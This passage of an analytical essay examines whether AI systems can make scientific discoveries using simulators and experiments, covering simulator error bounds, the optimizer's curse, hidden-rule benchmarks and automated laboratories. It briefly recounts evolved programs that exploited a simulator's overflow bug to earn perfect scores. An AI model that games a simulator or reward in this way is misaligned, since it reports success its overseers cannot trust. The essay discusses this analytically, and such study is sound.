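Hotz's example is the stock market. Somebody could download every past price, train a huge network on them and buy whatever it predicts will rise. Hedge funds already do this, and most of their managers aren't billionaires. An accurate model of the market would have to include the other funds' computers and the people who run them, and some of those computers may be modelling that model. He concludes that the strategy would dominate only for someone with more computing power than the rest of the market combined.

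Beating a rival doesn't always require simulating it in full. A trader who spots a rival's bad habit can profit from it without simulating the rival's whole computer. The poker program Libratus beat its human opponents without simulating their brains, because two-player poker has strategies that no opponent can beat on average. Markets, wars and negotiations mostly lack poker's fixed rules, so the same approach may not work there.

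Hotz's argument applies much less to physics and chemistry, because a catalyst doesn't change its behaviour when a chemist learns to predict it. Even if Hotz is right about markets, a good simulator could still help design a battery.

### How an error grows

All four kinds of error lead to wrong predictions of the next state, and a plan relies on many of these predictions in a row. Suppose an agent follows a fixed plan and gets a reward between 0 and R at every step. Researchers usually discount future rewards, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where γ is slightly less than 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. The plan's value is the expected sum of these discounted rewards.

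Let ε be the largest total variation distance, over all states and actions, between the simulator's prediction of the next state and the truth. This distance is the biggest gap between the probabilities that the two give to any event. If the simulator gives an event a probability of 50% and the true figure is 50.1%, the gap for that event is 0.001. Then

| V_real − V_simulated | ≤ γεR / (1 − γ)²

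This result is called the simulation lemma. One factor of (1 − γ) appears because a mistake can affect all future rewards, which are worth at most R/(1 − γ). The other appears because a mistake can happen at every step, and with this discounting a plan lasts the equivalent of 1/(1 − γ) steps. With γ = 0.99 and R = 1, both quantities are 100, so no plan can be worth more than 100. An ε of 0.001 allows an error of up to 9.9, and an ε of 0.01 allows an error of up to 99, almost as much as the best possible plan is worth.

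Even the worst simulator's error stays below the lemma's upper limit. For example, a warehouse robot earns one point for every step it stays upright. In the simulator it never falls, so its plan is worth 100. In the real warehouse, it has a one in a thousand chance at each step of tripping over a cable and never getting up. The plan is then worth 91, an error of 9. If the chance is one in a hundred, the plan is worth about 50, so the error is about 50, while the lemma's limit is 99. In each case, no simulator with the same ε can have a larger error.

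Most do much better. The robot is a bad case because falling over is permanent. A car that has drifted can use the lane markings to steer back, so its errors don't pile up. Total variation is also a harsh measure. If a simulator always puts the car one millimetre too far to the left, an error no driver would notice, its predicted position is never exactly right. Then ε is 1, the highest possible value, and the lemma gives no useful limit.

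The lemma shows that someone who has measured only the accuracy of single steps can't safely assume that a long plan will work, but it doesn't rule out useful long simulations.

### How search picks out the errors

The lemma applies to a plan chosen in advance. Letting an agent search for the best plan is more dangerous, because the agent tends to choose plans that the simulator overrates.

Suppose a simulator scores a million equally good battery designs, and each score has a normally distributed random error with standard deviation σ. The design with the highest score will look about 4.9σ better than it is. The figure is 3.2σ among a thousand designs and 6.1σ among a billion, so searching more designs makes the overestimate larger. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse.

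Real designs differ in quality, so the search does achieve something. If the true differences between designs have the same standard deviation, σ, as the errors, the winner among a million designs will look 6.9σ better than average, and on average half of that advantage will be real. If the errors are three times as large as the true differences, only a tenth of the apparent advantage will be real. The winner will still be better than average, but by only about a third as much as with a perfect simulator.

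This arithmetic makes simulators look more reliable than they are, because it assumes that their errors are independent. A simulator that underestimates heat will score every design that runs hot too highly, and running it again will give the same wrong answer. A learner can also move steadily towards designs that exploit the error, because each small step in that direction raises its score.

In the 1990s, Robert Feldt, a Swedish software researcher, used simulated evolution to write programs that control the brakes on a cable that catches landing aircraft. A good program would stop the plane without putting too much force on the plane or the pilot. Some of the evolved programs seemed almost perfect, but they braked so violently that the calculated force was too large for the computer to store, and the simulator recorded it as zero. Zero force earned a perfect score, although braking that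 hard would have seriously endangered a real pilot. Joel Lehman and colleagues retell the story in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of similar cases.

Feldt's case was easy to recognise as an error because people know that a plane can't stop without a force. A similar error in a simulation of an unfamiliar material could look like a breakthrough. Yang and colleagues list simulator artifacts among the things that can create apparent scientific progress without strengthening knowledge.

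### Remedies and the data they need

Engineers have known about these problems for a long time, and they have several ways of dealing with them.

One way to deal with a simulator's errors is to train the program in many slightly different simulators. For the robot hand, OpenAI varied the size of the cube, the friction of its surface and other properties, and widened the ranges as the program improved. A program that can handle all of these versions has a good chance of handling the real cube, even if none of them is exactly right.

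But training for every possibility can make a system very cautious. A car at 20 metres per second needs about 26 metres to brake on a dry road, where the coefficient of friction is about 0.8, and 102 metres on packed snow, where it is about 0.2. A car trained on the whole range would have to allow 102 metres for braking everywhere if it couldn't detect which surface it was on. OpenAI's network had a memory and seemed to adapt to the particular cube while handling it, which amounts to measuring the real world.

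The range also has to include the real value. On ice with a friction coefficient of 0.1, the car needs 204 metres to stop and would crash, so somebody has to measure enough real roads to set the limits. Varying the numbers also can't add a missing mechanism. The ozone models left out reactions on ice, and no choice of rates for the other reactions could have made up for that.

A second remedy is to use several simulators written by different teams. An agent can't easily exploit a bug in one simulator if its plan also has to work in the others. If three simulators have independent errors of size σ, the error of their average is about 0.58σ. But teams read the same textbooks and often share code, so their simulators' errors may be correlated. If the correlation is 0.5, averaging three simulators only reduces the error to 0.82σ, and averaging infinitely many can't get it below 0.71σ. To find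 out how much of the error they share, somebody has to compare the simulators with measurements.

A learned surrogate is a neural network that imitates a slow simulator and runs much faster. LeCun and Manyika discuss work by Shirley Ho at the Flatiron Institute in New York on simulating the early universe. Nobody can run the full equations for the whole universe, but a researcher can run them in a small cube, train a network to predict what happens in the cube without all the details, and use many copies of the network to simulate a much larger region. The researcher can then change an assumption, for example about dark matter, and see whether the simulated universe still produces galaxies like the real ones.

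The surrogate learns from the small simulation, so it will copy any wrong physics in it, and it may add errors of its own in conditions that never occurred in the cube. In Ho's approach, the evidence about dark matter comes from the comparison with galaxies that astronomers have observed. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, describes a similar use of world models in science, in which a scientist runs a virtual experiment in the model and then does the real one to see what actually happens.

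The most direct remedy is to keep correcting the simulator with real data. Lee thinks Waymo's simulator is good because the company can check it against tens of millions of miles of real driving. This works best for situations that resemble those in the data. For example, if a simulated car's brakes are too strong and its tyres are too slippery, the two errors may cancel out on a dry road but produce the wrong stopping distance in the rain. Discoveries tend to lie outside the range of existing data, where such correction is least reliable.

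When a result is unexpected, it can also be hard to know what to correct. Yang and colleagues point out that the cause may be a wrong theory, a faulty measurement, a hidden influence or a mistake in the simulator, among other things. Someone who always adjusted the simulator to match the instruments would sometimes build measurement errors into it.

All of these methods use measurements of the target world, but some need many more than others. Choosing a range for friction may take an afternoon of testing a few kinds of tyre, whereas Waymo needed years of driving. In many projects, a little data is enough to make a lot of simulation useful, and Lee somewhat understates this.

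### Discoveries inside known physics

Simulators have already led to discoveries where the physics is well tested. The physicist Mario Krenn uses computer programs to design experiments in quantum optics, which studies individual particles of light. *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* (Krenn and Champion, 2026) reports that these programs have found setups that no human physicist could find, including ways to create complex entanglement (a quantum link between particles) and designs for very sensitive gravitational-wave detectors. Laboratories have built many of the experiments.

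One such design led to a new way of entangling photons in 2017. It sends light from different crystals along the same path, so that nobody can tell which crystal a photon came from. Krenn's group usually needed weeks to understand a computer's solution. In 2021 they introduced an algorithm called Theseus, which represents an experiment as a graph, a set of points joined by lines, and removes every line that isn't needed. When Theseus solved a problem about entangling simple two-state particles, the physicists could see at once why the solution worked, and they extended it to particles with more states.

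Krenn's programs search a space of designs and don't play against themselves, but they get their results from a simulator as AlphaZero does from the rules of chess. This makes it very hard to defend the unqualified version of the fourth step, that such methods can't yield discoveries about nature. The qualified version fits this case well. Physicists had tested the rules for photons, crystals and mirrors for decades, so errors in the simulator's laws were tiny. Errors from limited computing power were also tiny, because an experiment with a few photons is small enough to compute. Krenn could choose the starting conditions because he was designing the experiment.

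Many more discoveries may be possible in the same way, because a law can have consequences nobody has noticed. Einstein predicted in 1925 that a gas cold enough would collapse into a single quantum state, and physicists first made such a gas in 1995. Theorists described quantum teleportation in 1993, four years before a laboratory achieved it. The designers of the first hydrogen bombs depended heavily on calculation, because they could hardly do experiments under the conditions inside a nuclear explosion.

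Theorists have missed things too. In 1982, experimenters cooled a thin layer of electrons in a strong magnetic field and found an effect that only made sense if particles with a third of an electron's charge carried the current. Physicists had known the laws that govern electrons for more than 50 years, but nobody had predicted this from them. A good enough simulator might have shown it. The room-temperature superconductor that Demis Hassabis hoped for in 2017 may be another discovery that a simulator could make, since it would probably need no new laws.

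This is the best argument for King's side. If many undiscovered phenomena follow from known laws, then progress depends mainly on how much computation it takes to derive them, and AI is good at reducing that amount. Nobody knows how many such phenomena there are. Even with a perfect law, though, an approximate calculation can predict something that isn't there. Calculations using density functional theory have predicted many materials that chemists haven't managed to make.

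### Ineffable Intelligence's superlearner

David Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is investing heavily in AI that learns from experience. In April it raised $1.1 billion, the largest first funding round ever in Europe, at a valuation of $5 billion, according to Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*. The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence* quotes his goal as an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge." In June the company chose Google Cloud to supply its computing power, which is due to include one of the largest clusters of NVIDIA's new Vera Rubin chips, according to Morningstar's *Ineffable Intelligence Selects Google Cloud To Power Its Superintelligence Mission*.

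Two investors' descriptions suggest that the agent will get its experience from simulators or other software. Sequoia, one of the lead investors, describes an agent that learns from its own actions "in a world built to teach it", with no pre-training and no imitation of people. Lightspeed's *Ineffable Intelligence* refers to "interaction with engineering environments", although an engineering environment could also be a real workshop.

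The programmers who build a simulated world also choose its laws. An agent that started from nothing and worked out Newton's law of gravity inside a physics simulator would be a remarkable achievement in machine learning, but it would be recovering a law that programmers had taken from astronomers and written into the simulator. Even if none of the agent's training examples came from humans, it would still rely on human data, because the simulator's constants and equations took people centuries to work out.

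NVIDIA, which is designing infrastructure with the company, writes that reinforcement-learning agents can "convert computation into new knowledge." This is fair for mathematics and programming, where the software is itself the world the agent is studying. AlphaProof, which Silver also worked on, is a good example. The claim could also be fair for engineering problems in well-tested physics, like Krenn's, but it can't be true of a physical law that nobody has measured.

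Richard Sutton, Silver's former co-author, seems to have doubts about simulated worlds. He has founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the two believe that the world is massively more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep updating its approximations. They also call synthetic data "a big mistake". Sutton and Silver still agree that agents should learn from experience, but if the world is as complex as Sutton believes, an agent couldn't learn everything it needs in a simulator.

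Ineffable's recent hires are a clue to its plans. Kahn reported in September that the company had added six people it calls cofounders, three of whom worked with Silver on AlphaStar, the program that mastered StarCraft II. AlphaStar learned in an exact copy of the game it would play, but it still began by imitating human games, which Ineffable's approach rules out. Another of the six, Lasse Espeholt, helped build Google's MetNet weather models, which learned from radar and satellite measurements. The company confirmed the hires but wouldn't comment further, so it's unclear whether it plans to use measurements like these.

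One version of the plan avoids most of these objections. The company could train its agent in thousands of invented worlds, each with different laws, and reward it for working out how each world behaves. The worlds wouldn't need to be accurate, because the agent would be learning how to investigate rather than the laws of any particular world. This would extend the method behind OpenAI's robot hand from varying friction and size to varying the laws themselves. An agent trained this way might need far fewer measurements than a human scientist to understand something new, but it would still have to get them from the real world.

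## What experiments add, and what they cost

Astronomers could learn a lot about gravity by watching, because the planets happen to lie at different distances from the Sun. Chemists and biologists often have to create such variety themselves by intervention, which means deliberately setting some condition to see what follows.

### Choosing what to try

Suppose a chemist has run the same reaction hundreds of times. Half of the batches turn blue in the first minute. An hour later, 99% of the blue batches have given a good yield, compared with 1% of the clear ones. One theory is that a blue compound forms in some batches by chance and speeds up the reaction. Another is that the blue compound has no effect, and that half of the bottles of starting material contain traces of copper, which both turns the liquid blue and speeds up the reaction.

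Both theories predict exactly these percentages, so the likelihood ratio is 1 for every batch, and more batches would not change the odds. Testing the bottles for copper would show which theory is right, but only someone who already suspected copper would run that test.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes do(x) for setting x deliberately, as opposed to finding it already set. In this case,

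P(good | blue) = 0.99 under both theories

P(good | do(blue)) = 0.99 under the compound theory, 0.50 under the copper theory

The second line describes what happens if the chemist adds the blue compound to a batch picked at random. Under the copper theory, the compound makes no difference, and half of all batches do well with or without it.

She can do better by adding the compound to a batch that has stayed clear. The compound theory now predicts a 99% chance of a good yield, and the copper theory predicts 1%. If the theories were equally likely beforehand, this single batch will put the odds at 99 to 1 in favor of one of them. She would learn nothing by adding more of the compound to a batch that is already blue, because both theories predict a 99% chance of a good yield. Of the one bit she could learn, she gets on average 0.92 from the clear batch, 0.28 from the random batch and none from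 the blue batch.

The same procedure works for any number of theories. The experimenter gives each one a probability and works out what it predicts for every experiment she could run. She picks the experiment where the predictions differ most, allowing for measurement error and cost. Then she runs it, updates the probabilities with Bayes's theorem and starts again.

The theories can all be inaccurate in detail at first, but they have to make different predictions, and at least one has to be close enough to the truth to repair.

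The loop can still go wrong. If the chemist's supply of the blue compound contained copper, a clear batch would do well under either theory, and she might wrongly blame the compound. The true cause might also be something she hasn't listed, such as a warm shelf. In *The Physical World is the Hidden Compute*, a self-described fairly speculative essay, Dsouza argues that coming up with hypotheses is often easier than deciding which ones to test when experiments are scarce, and what to conclude from an ambiguous result.

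### Seventy games without rules

The easiest way to test an AI on this loop is to put it in a hidden-rule world, an artificial environment whose rules it must discover by acting. *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) contains 70 such worlds, all built by hand. Each is a text game in which the player starts out knowing neither the rules nor the goal. The player sees a short string of characters, often a single line, and responds with one keystroke. Each level allows a limited number of steps, but many games have a "creative mode" where the player can experiment without using up steps.

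In one game, the player learns that an object marked "n" can build a bridge across a barrier, then meets a barrier three times as wide. The player experiments in creative mode, finds that standing on a "~" triples the object's effect, and goes back to build a longer bridge. In another game, lilies grow only on the graves of roses.

Claude Opus 5 won 50 of the 70 games, Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18, and the weakest model, Qwen 3.6 27B, won one. The eight models that played the full set together won 57 different games, but only 9 of the 20 in the two hardest tiers. Most models played each game only once, so small differences between their scores mean little.

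At least one person beat each game on the first attempt. The researchers looked for players in places such as puzzle-solving communities and used the results only to confirm that a human could win, so the results don't show how well an average person would do. Some games took people more than an hour.

To check that finding the rules was the hard part, Battleday and colleagues gave Gemini a short description of each game's rules and winning condition, without any advice on strategy. It then won 69 games instead of 18 and almost stopped using creative mode. Gemini could evidently plan well enough, and its main problem was the lack of an accurate model of the game. Opus 5 worked out such a model by itself in most of the games. Both had the same opportunities to experiment, so the gap between Opus 5's 50 wins and Gemini's 18 must come from how they used those opportunities.

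### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, also consists of games without instructions. The games are played on a two-dimensional grid, and players score higher if they use fewer actions. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the best AI model scored about 0.5%. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one test harness and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

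A harness is the software that shows the model the game, passes on its moves and controls what information it retains. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

The better memory also cut the cost of the test from $26,000 to about $19,000. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points above its score in the Standard harness at maximum effort. On cases Astra solved in both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast.

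Which score matters depends on the question. Comparing models requires the same harness for each, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the Standard one. TNW admits that its own launch coverage compared that figure with Astra's 99.9%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* uses the 99.9% score to claim that the model "saturates" the benchmark. That is a reasonable description of what the model and its memory can do together, but much of the apparent jump from Sol to Astra came from the memory. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a large effect of this kind from the same two features in tests of Sol.

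Neither feature gives the model any information about the games. The model still has to get that from its own actions, and the harness affects how much it keeps. According to ARC Prize, Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact world models, wrote their mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

ARC-AGI-3 and DiG-bench test somewhat different skills. When Battleday and colleagues translated five ARC-AGI-3 games into text, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every level, so some of ARC-AGI-3's difficulty must come from its visual format. Prime Agent, a system that runs Opus 5, had scored 95.5% on ARC-AGI-3's public games, but when they tested it on the two hardest tiers of DiG-bench, it did no better than Opus 5 in the basic harness. That harness already preserved a model's reasoning between moves where the provider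 allowed it, which may be why more elaborate software added so little.

### Real laws and altered ones

*SCIGAME* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) is closer to science because its worlds are based on published formulas. The researchers took 20 relations from the history of science and 24 from papers published between 30 April and 15 September 2026, after the reported training cut-offs of the models they tested. They wrote two simulators for each relation, one with the original law and one with an altered version, which might have a different exponent or an extra term. The AI had to submit a formula, which the researchers tested on inputs the AI hadn't seen.

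In some runs the AI received no observations, and in others it received four that the researchers had selected. In a third condition, the AI chose its own experiments and had to follow the loop explicitly. Before each experiment, it stated at least two hypotheses, its confidence in each, and the result each predicted. It could stop only when its confidence in one hypothesis passed a threshold.

Prior knowledge misled some of the models. The clearest evidence comes from an easier version of the task, which supplied a formula combining a familiar classical law with an altered one, so the AI only had to work out which applied. With four observations, GPT-5.6 Luna predicted accurately in 95% of runs when the familiar law was true, but in only 45% when the altered law was true. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% in both cases. With no observations, Astra scored 98.3% on the familiar laws and zero on the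 altered ones. It evidently also started with a strong bias toward the familiar laws, but four observations were enough to overcome it.

When given no candidate formulas, no model found the exact form of an altered classical law from four observations. For the original laws, success rates ranged from 18% to 67%. Zhao and colleagues also attribute this difference to prior knowledge, but the evidence is weaker here. Four observations may be enough to confirm a law that a model already knows but too few to work out an unfamiliar one, even for a model with no expectations.

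The next table shows how several models did on altered versions of the recent relations, again without formulas to choose from. A run counts as accurate if every prediction on the hidden inputs is within a set tolerance.

| Model | Accurate with four preset observations (%) | Accurate with its own experiments (%) | Exact formula with its own experiments (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 41.7 | 98.6 | 16.7 |
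| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.1 | 73.6 | 13.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 29.2 | 68.1 | 12.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29.2 | 22.2 | 8.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 27.8 | 22.2 | 11.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.6 | 5.6 | 1.4 |

Astra, Sol and GPT-5.5 did much better when they chose their own experiments than when they were given preset observations. The other six models, including three not shown here, did worse when they chose their own. A weak experimenter may waste its observations or stop too early, while preset observations at least give it a sensible selection.

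However, the table doesn't show how much the strong models gained from choosing their experiments, because they could also run as many as they liked. Successful runs on these altered laws mostly took between 9 and 64 experiments, and a few of Astra's took more than 256. At eight observations, Astra's success rate was 65.3% with preset observations and 30.6% when it chose its own experiments. But this comparison favors preset observations, because those runs had to give an answer after eight, while runs that were still choosing experiments counted as unsolved. A fair test would give both kinds of run the same number of observations and require both to answer.

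Terra's results show that a good explanation can accompany inaccurate predictions. Its explanations of these altered laws scored 0.815 out of 1, although its predictions were accurate in only 5.6% of runs. Astra scored the explanations on whether they described the effects correctly and stayed within the evidence. Similarly, someone can correctly explain that a longer pendulum swings more slowly and still use the wrong exponent to predict how long each swing takes.

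Astra had nearly the opposite problem. Its predictions were accurate in 98.6% of runs, but it found the exact formula in only 16.7%. For altered classical laws, those figures were 95% and 1.7%. According to Zhao and colleagues, powerful models tend to fit polynomials (sums of powers such as x² and x³) instead of looking for a formula that makes physical sense. A polynomial can closely match the data but give very inaccurate predictions outside their range.

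Requiring the exact formula is a harsh test, though. The simulators round many of their readings, so two different formulas can give the same results in every permitted experiment, and simplicity would be the only basis for choosing between them.

### What invented worlds leave out

Success in these games shows that an AI can discover rules nobody gave it. It doesn't need an accurate world model in advance, because it can build one from the results of its actions. By this report's definition, Astra inhabits an ARC-AGI-3 game, and its discoveries about that game are real.

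The games don't provide any facts about nature, however. A player who learns that lilies grow on the graves of roses hasn't learned any botany. SciGame's original relations do come from science, but other people had already discovered them.

The games are also easier to investigate than nature. Their designers made sure that players can find the rules with the available actions, and reaching the next level confirms that a player has done something right. Experiments give results at once, and SciGame's measurements contain no random noise. A biologist has no guarantee that a short rule exists. She may wait weeks for cells to grow, get a different result the second time, and not know whether the theory is wrong or the incubator is faulty.

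Battleday and colleagues speculate that recent models do well because AI companies now train them in a vast range of artificial environments, so that a short new game often resembles a mixture of ones they have already seen. If that is right, how well the skill carries over to a laboratory will depend on how closely laboratory problems resemble the training games, which DiG-bench can't measure.

### Trial and error at laboratory speed

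In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", Silver and Sutton expect agents to design and carry out real experiments by themselves, operating telescopes and laboratory robots and correcting their world models as results come in. They predict that data from such experience will eventually exceed human data in both quantity and quality. But they concede that a new drug would still need trials that nobody could complete overnight, and that such delays might act as "a natural brake" on AI's self-improvement.

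Silver discussed this limit with two particle physicists at a panel in Heidelberg in September 2025, which Harris (2025) describes in *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science*. One of them, Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad, works on an experiment at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, where a person adjusts magnets in real time to keep the protons on course. An AI could in principle learn the job by trial and error, but Åarrestad warned that an error could send the protons into a wall and melt the beam pipe.

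Kyle Cranmer of the University of Wisconsin–Madison objected more generally that experiments on a physical system take time and money even when nothing breaks. He said reinforcement learning should work well where trials are very fast and essentially free, as in Go. Silver agreed that the method isn't always suitable, and recommended using it in areas where an AI can learn from small mistakes how to avoid big ones.

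Cranmer also doubted that particle physics was the best place to start, because its theories already predict some quantities to many decimal places. He suggested starting with the flow of air in the atmosphere, which scientists can't describe as neatly from first principles.

AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours of training, or about 1,360 a second. A laboratory that ran 100 experiments a day would need about 1,200 years to run 44 million. A thousand such laboratories could do it in 15 months, but only if they could plan most of the experiments without waiting for earlier results. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero updated its network 700,000 times during those nine hours, each time building on what it had already learned. If each round of experiments took a week and depended on the one before, 700,000 rounds would take more than 13,000 years, regardless of the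 number of laboratories.

A scientist should need far fewer than 44 million experiments, though. AlphaZero started with random moves, whereas a scientist starts with theories and can choose experiments that distinguish between them. Ideally, each result would rule out half of the remaining theories, and 20 experiments could pick one out of a million. Real experiments are noisier, and the right theory may not be among those considered, but choosing experiments well can still greatly reduce the number needed. Cranmer's objection is therefore weaker against an agent that does this than against one that learns by blind trial and error.

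Experiments can also be faster than the alternatives, because a complicated reaction may be easier to run than to simulate. Dsouza describes an experiment as a way of using the physical world to do a computation.

### How far faster thinking can speed up science

Duraisamy, in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, estimates how much slow experiments could hold AI back. Karthik Duraisamy, who studies turbulence, borrows Amdahl's law from computer engineering. If AI can do a fraction f of the work S times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

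1 / (1 − f + f/S)

With f = 0.4 and S = 90, for instance, the project goes only 1.65 times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, the speed-up would be only 1/(1 − f), because the rest of the work would still take as long as before.

Duraisamy estimates that thinking and routine labour make up about 90% of the bottleneck in pure mathematics, so AI could speed it up at most tenfold. For commercial aviation, he puts the fraction that AI could address at 30%, which limits the speed-up to a factor of about 1.4. A better wing design still needs prototypes, thousands of hours of physical tests and safety approval, and then somebody has to build the factories. Both fractions are rough guesses that he doesn't claim to have measured.

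The formula also applies only if AI leaves the rest of the work unchanged. Suppose a project is 30% thinking and 70% experiments. If AI makes the thinking instant, the project goes 1.4 times as fast. But if AI also halves the number of experiments needed by choosing them better, the project takes 35% of the original time, which is 2.9 times as fast. Duraisamy acknowledges that the proportions could change in this way. His limit holds for experiments that nobody can skip, such as a safety trial that has to follow patients for five years.

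Sometimes an AI can learn from experiments that people have already done. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, takes seconds to find a structure that might once have taken an entire doctoral thesis. But it learned from structures that scientists had measured in the laboratory, and Duraisamy estimates that producing that data probably took 100,000 years of doctoral work. To repeat this success in a field without such records, people or robots would first need to collect them.

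### Laboratories with an AI in the loop

AI systems have begun to run parts of real experiments. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported an attempt to lower the cost of making proteins without living cells, using the molecular machinery that cells contain. The language model GPT-5 designed the mixtures, Ginkgo's robots tested them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next round. After six rounds and more than 36,000 different mixtures, the cost of making the test protein was 40% lower than with the best earlier method.

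This is a large number of experiments for a laboratory, but AlphaZero played as many games of chess in less than half a minute. GPT-5 had a clear target and a well-understood process to improve, and people still prepared and loaded the materials. The companies tested the mixture on one protein, so a different mixture might work best for another. The work produced a better recipe but didn't require a new theory of how cells make proteins.

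Robin, a system from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, worked on the more open question of how to treat the dry form of age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. It proposed helping cells at the back of the eye to clear away debris, and suggested drugs that might do this. Human scientists tested the drugs on cells in the laboratory. Robin analysed the results and proposed further experiments, including one to measure which genes had become more active. FutureHouse described Robin in 2025, and the journal *Nature* published the work in May 2026.

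The most promising drug was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma. FutureHouse said that nobody had previously proposed it for dry macular degeneration, but researchers had already studied the same class of drugs in connection with macular degeneration, so the proposal was new only in its specifics. The experiments show an effect on cells in a dish. Clinical trials would have to test whether ripasudil preserves anyone's sight, and an AI can't speed those up much.

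The best-known dispute over novelty concerns the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, which in 2023 used software and robots to make inorganic materials that calculations had predicted to be stable. The lab tested about 350 recipes in 17 days, and its team reported making 41 new compounds out of 58 targets. The following year, a group that included the chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop concluded that none of the 41 was new. They argued that the software had misidentified most of the products and that the others were already known.

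Many of the errors concerned the arrangement of atoms. The calculations had predicted crystals in which each kind of atom has its own fixed positions, but the critics thought the robots had often made known materials in which different kinds of atoms are distributed at random over the same positions. The two can produce very similar X-ray patterns, and the A-Lab's software had identified the samples as the predicted, ordered structure. Trying more recipes of the same kind would have repeated the mistake, but a closer analysis of the existing samples could expose it.

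## Whether this is a separate barrier

The A-Lab's critics found its mistakes by re-examining measurements the lab had already made, so that failure was mostly one of reasoning. But no one could have worked out the exponent in the law of gravity by reasoning alone, before people had measured gravity or its effects. The fifth step of the modelling claim is that the lack of an accurate world model is a separate barrier. One way to test this is to ask what difficulty remains when a system has everything else it needs.

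### Removing one shortage at a time

A barrier is separate if it would remain after every other barrier was removed. A driver with an empty tank who is stuck behind a fallen tree has two separate problems, because filling the tank won't move the tree. But an empty tank and a lack of fuel are the same problem, because filling the tank fixes both.

A system that reasoned perfectly, drawing every conclusion its data support, would find many proofs that people have missed and would choose its experiments well. But if its only data were a recording of one object on one circular orbit, it still couldn't tell an inverse-square force from the pull of a spring.

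With unlimited computing power, a program could list all possible proofs in order of length and have Lean check each one, so it would find a proof of any statement that has one. Chemists could solve the equations for electrons exactly, and if the known laws allow a room-temperature superconductor, a search through simulated compounds would find one. But the extra computing power would not help the programmer who picked gravity's exponent by tossing a coin, who would still have an even chance of being wrong.

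A perfect proof checker would change little, because Lean is already close to one. Even a hypothetical oracle that gave the truth value of every statement in arithmetic, including those the axioms leave undecided, could not supply the exponent.

Suppose instead that every physically possible experiment were free and gave its result immediately. The system could then measure the force between two bodies at many distances, work out the exponent in the force law, and so build the accurate model it had lacked.

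| Shortage removed | Proof of a given theorem | Room-temperature superconductor | Gravity's exponent, if nobody had measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Often solved | Perhaps solved | Not solved |
| Computing power | Solved, if a proof exists | Solved, if known laws allow one | Not solved |
| Judging proofs | Not solved | Not solved | Not solved |
| Experiments | Not solved | Solved, if one exists | Solved |

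The lack of a model is therefore separate from any lack of reasoning, computing power or proof-checking, as claimed in the fifth step, but not from a lack of evidence, since free experiments remove it wherever an experiment is possible. Even with free experiments, an AI couldn't learn some facts, such as which of two laws is true if they agree in every experiment anyone could run, but human scientists couldn't learn those either. To show a further barrier, someone would have to find a difficulty that remains even with free experiments and perfect reasoning.

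### Duraisamy's three gaps

In *Active Inference AI Systems for Scientific Discovery*, Duraisamy (2025) argues that three gaps keep current AI from real discovery. The abstraction gap separates statistical patterns from the concepts scientists use, such as conservation laws. The reasoning gap separates knowing which things occur together from knowing what would happen if someone changed one of them. The reality gap separates computation from the experiments needed to determine which ideas are true, and he describes it as a barrier that "pure scaling may not cross."

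His example of the need for abstraction is El Niño, the periodic warming of the Pacific, which the local equations of the atmosphere don't directly predict. Yet climate models that run such equations for the air and the ocean produce swings like El Niño. The pattern follows from the equations, but a scientist can miss it for lack of the large amount of computing needed to produce it or the reasoning needed to notice and name it.

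Duraisamy bases his argument for the reality gap on Gödel's incompleteness theorems and Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility. He thinks they imply that a system that only computes could never find every truth about nature. Neither idea is enough to support that conclusion.

Gödel showed that axioms strong enough for arithmetic leave some statements about numbers undecided. They also leave the exponent in the law of gravity undecided, but for the much simpler reason that they aren't about gravity. Alfred Tarski proved that the axioms of elementary Euclidean geometry, unlike those of arithmetic, settle every statement in their own language. Physicists still had to measure physical space to find out whether it is Euclidean, and near the Sun it isn't. So experiments would be necessary even if Gödel's theorem were false. Experiments also can't settle all the statements that the axioms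 leave undecided, because no laboratory can check a statement about infinitely many numbers. But a system that can't discover all truths might still discover the next law of physics.

Irreducibility concerns the time it takes to work out the results of a rule, and unlimited computing power would remove that barrier. Duraisamy adds that people usually have to find Wolfram's pockets of reducibility by experiment. But the network that learned to predict rule 54 found shortcuts using only data a computer had produced by running the rule.

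Duraisamy also cites the physicist Roger Penrose, who holds that human insight goes beyond any algorithm. Most logicians reject Penrose's argument. If it were right, machines should struggle most with mathematics, where they have recently had some of their greatest successes.

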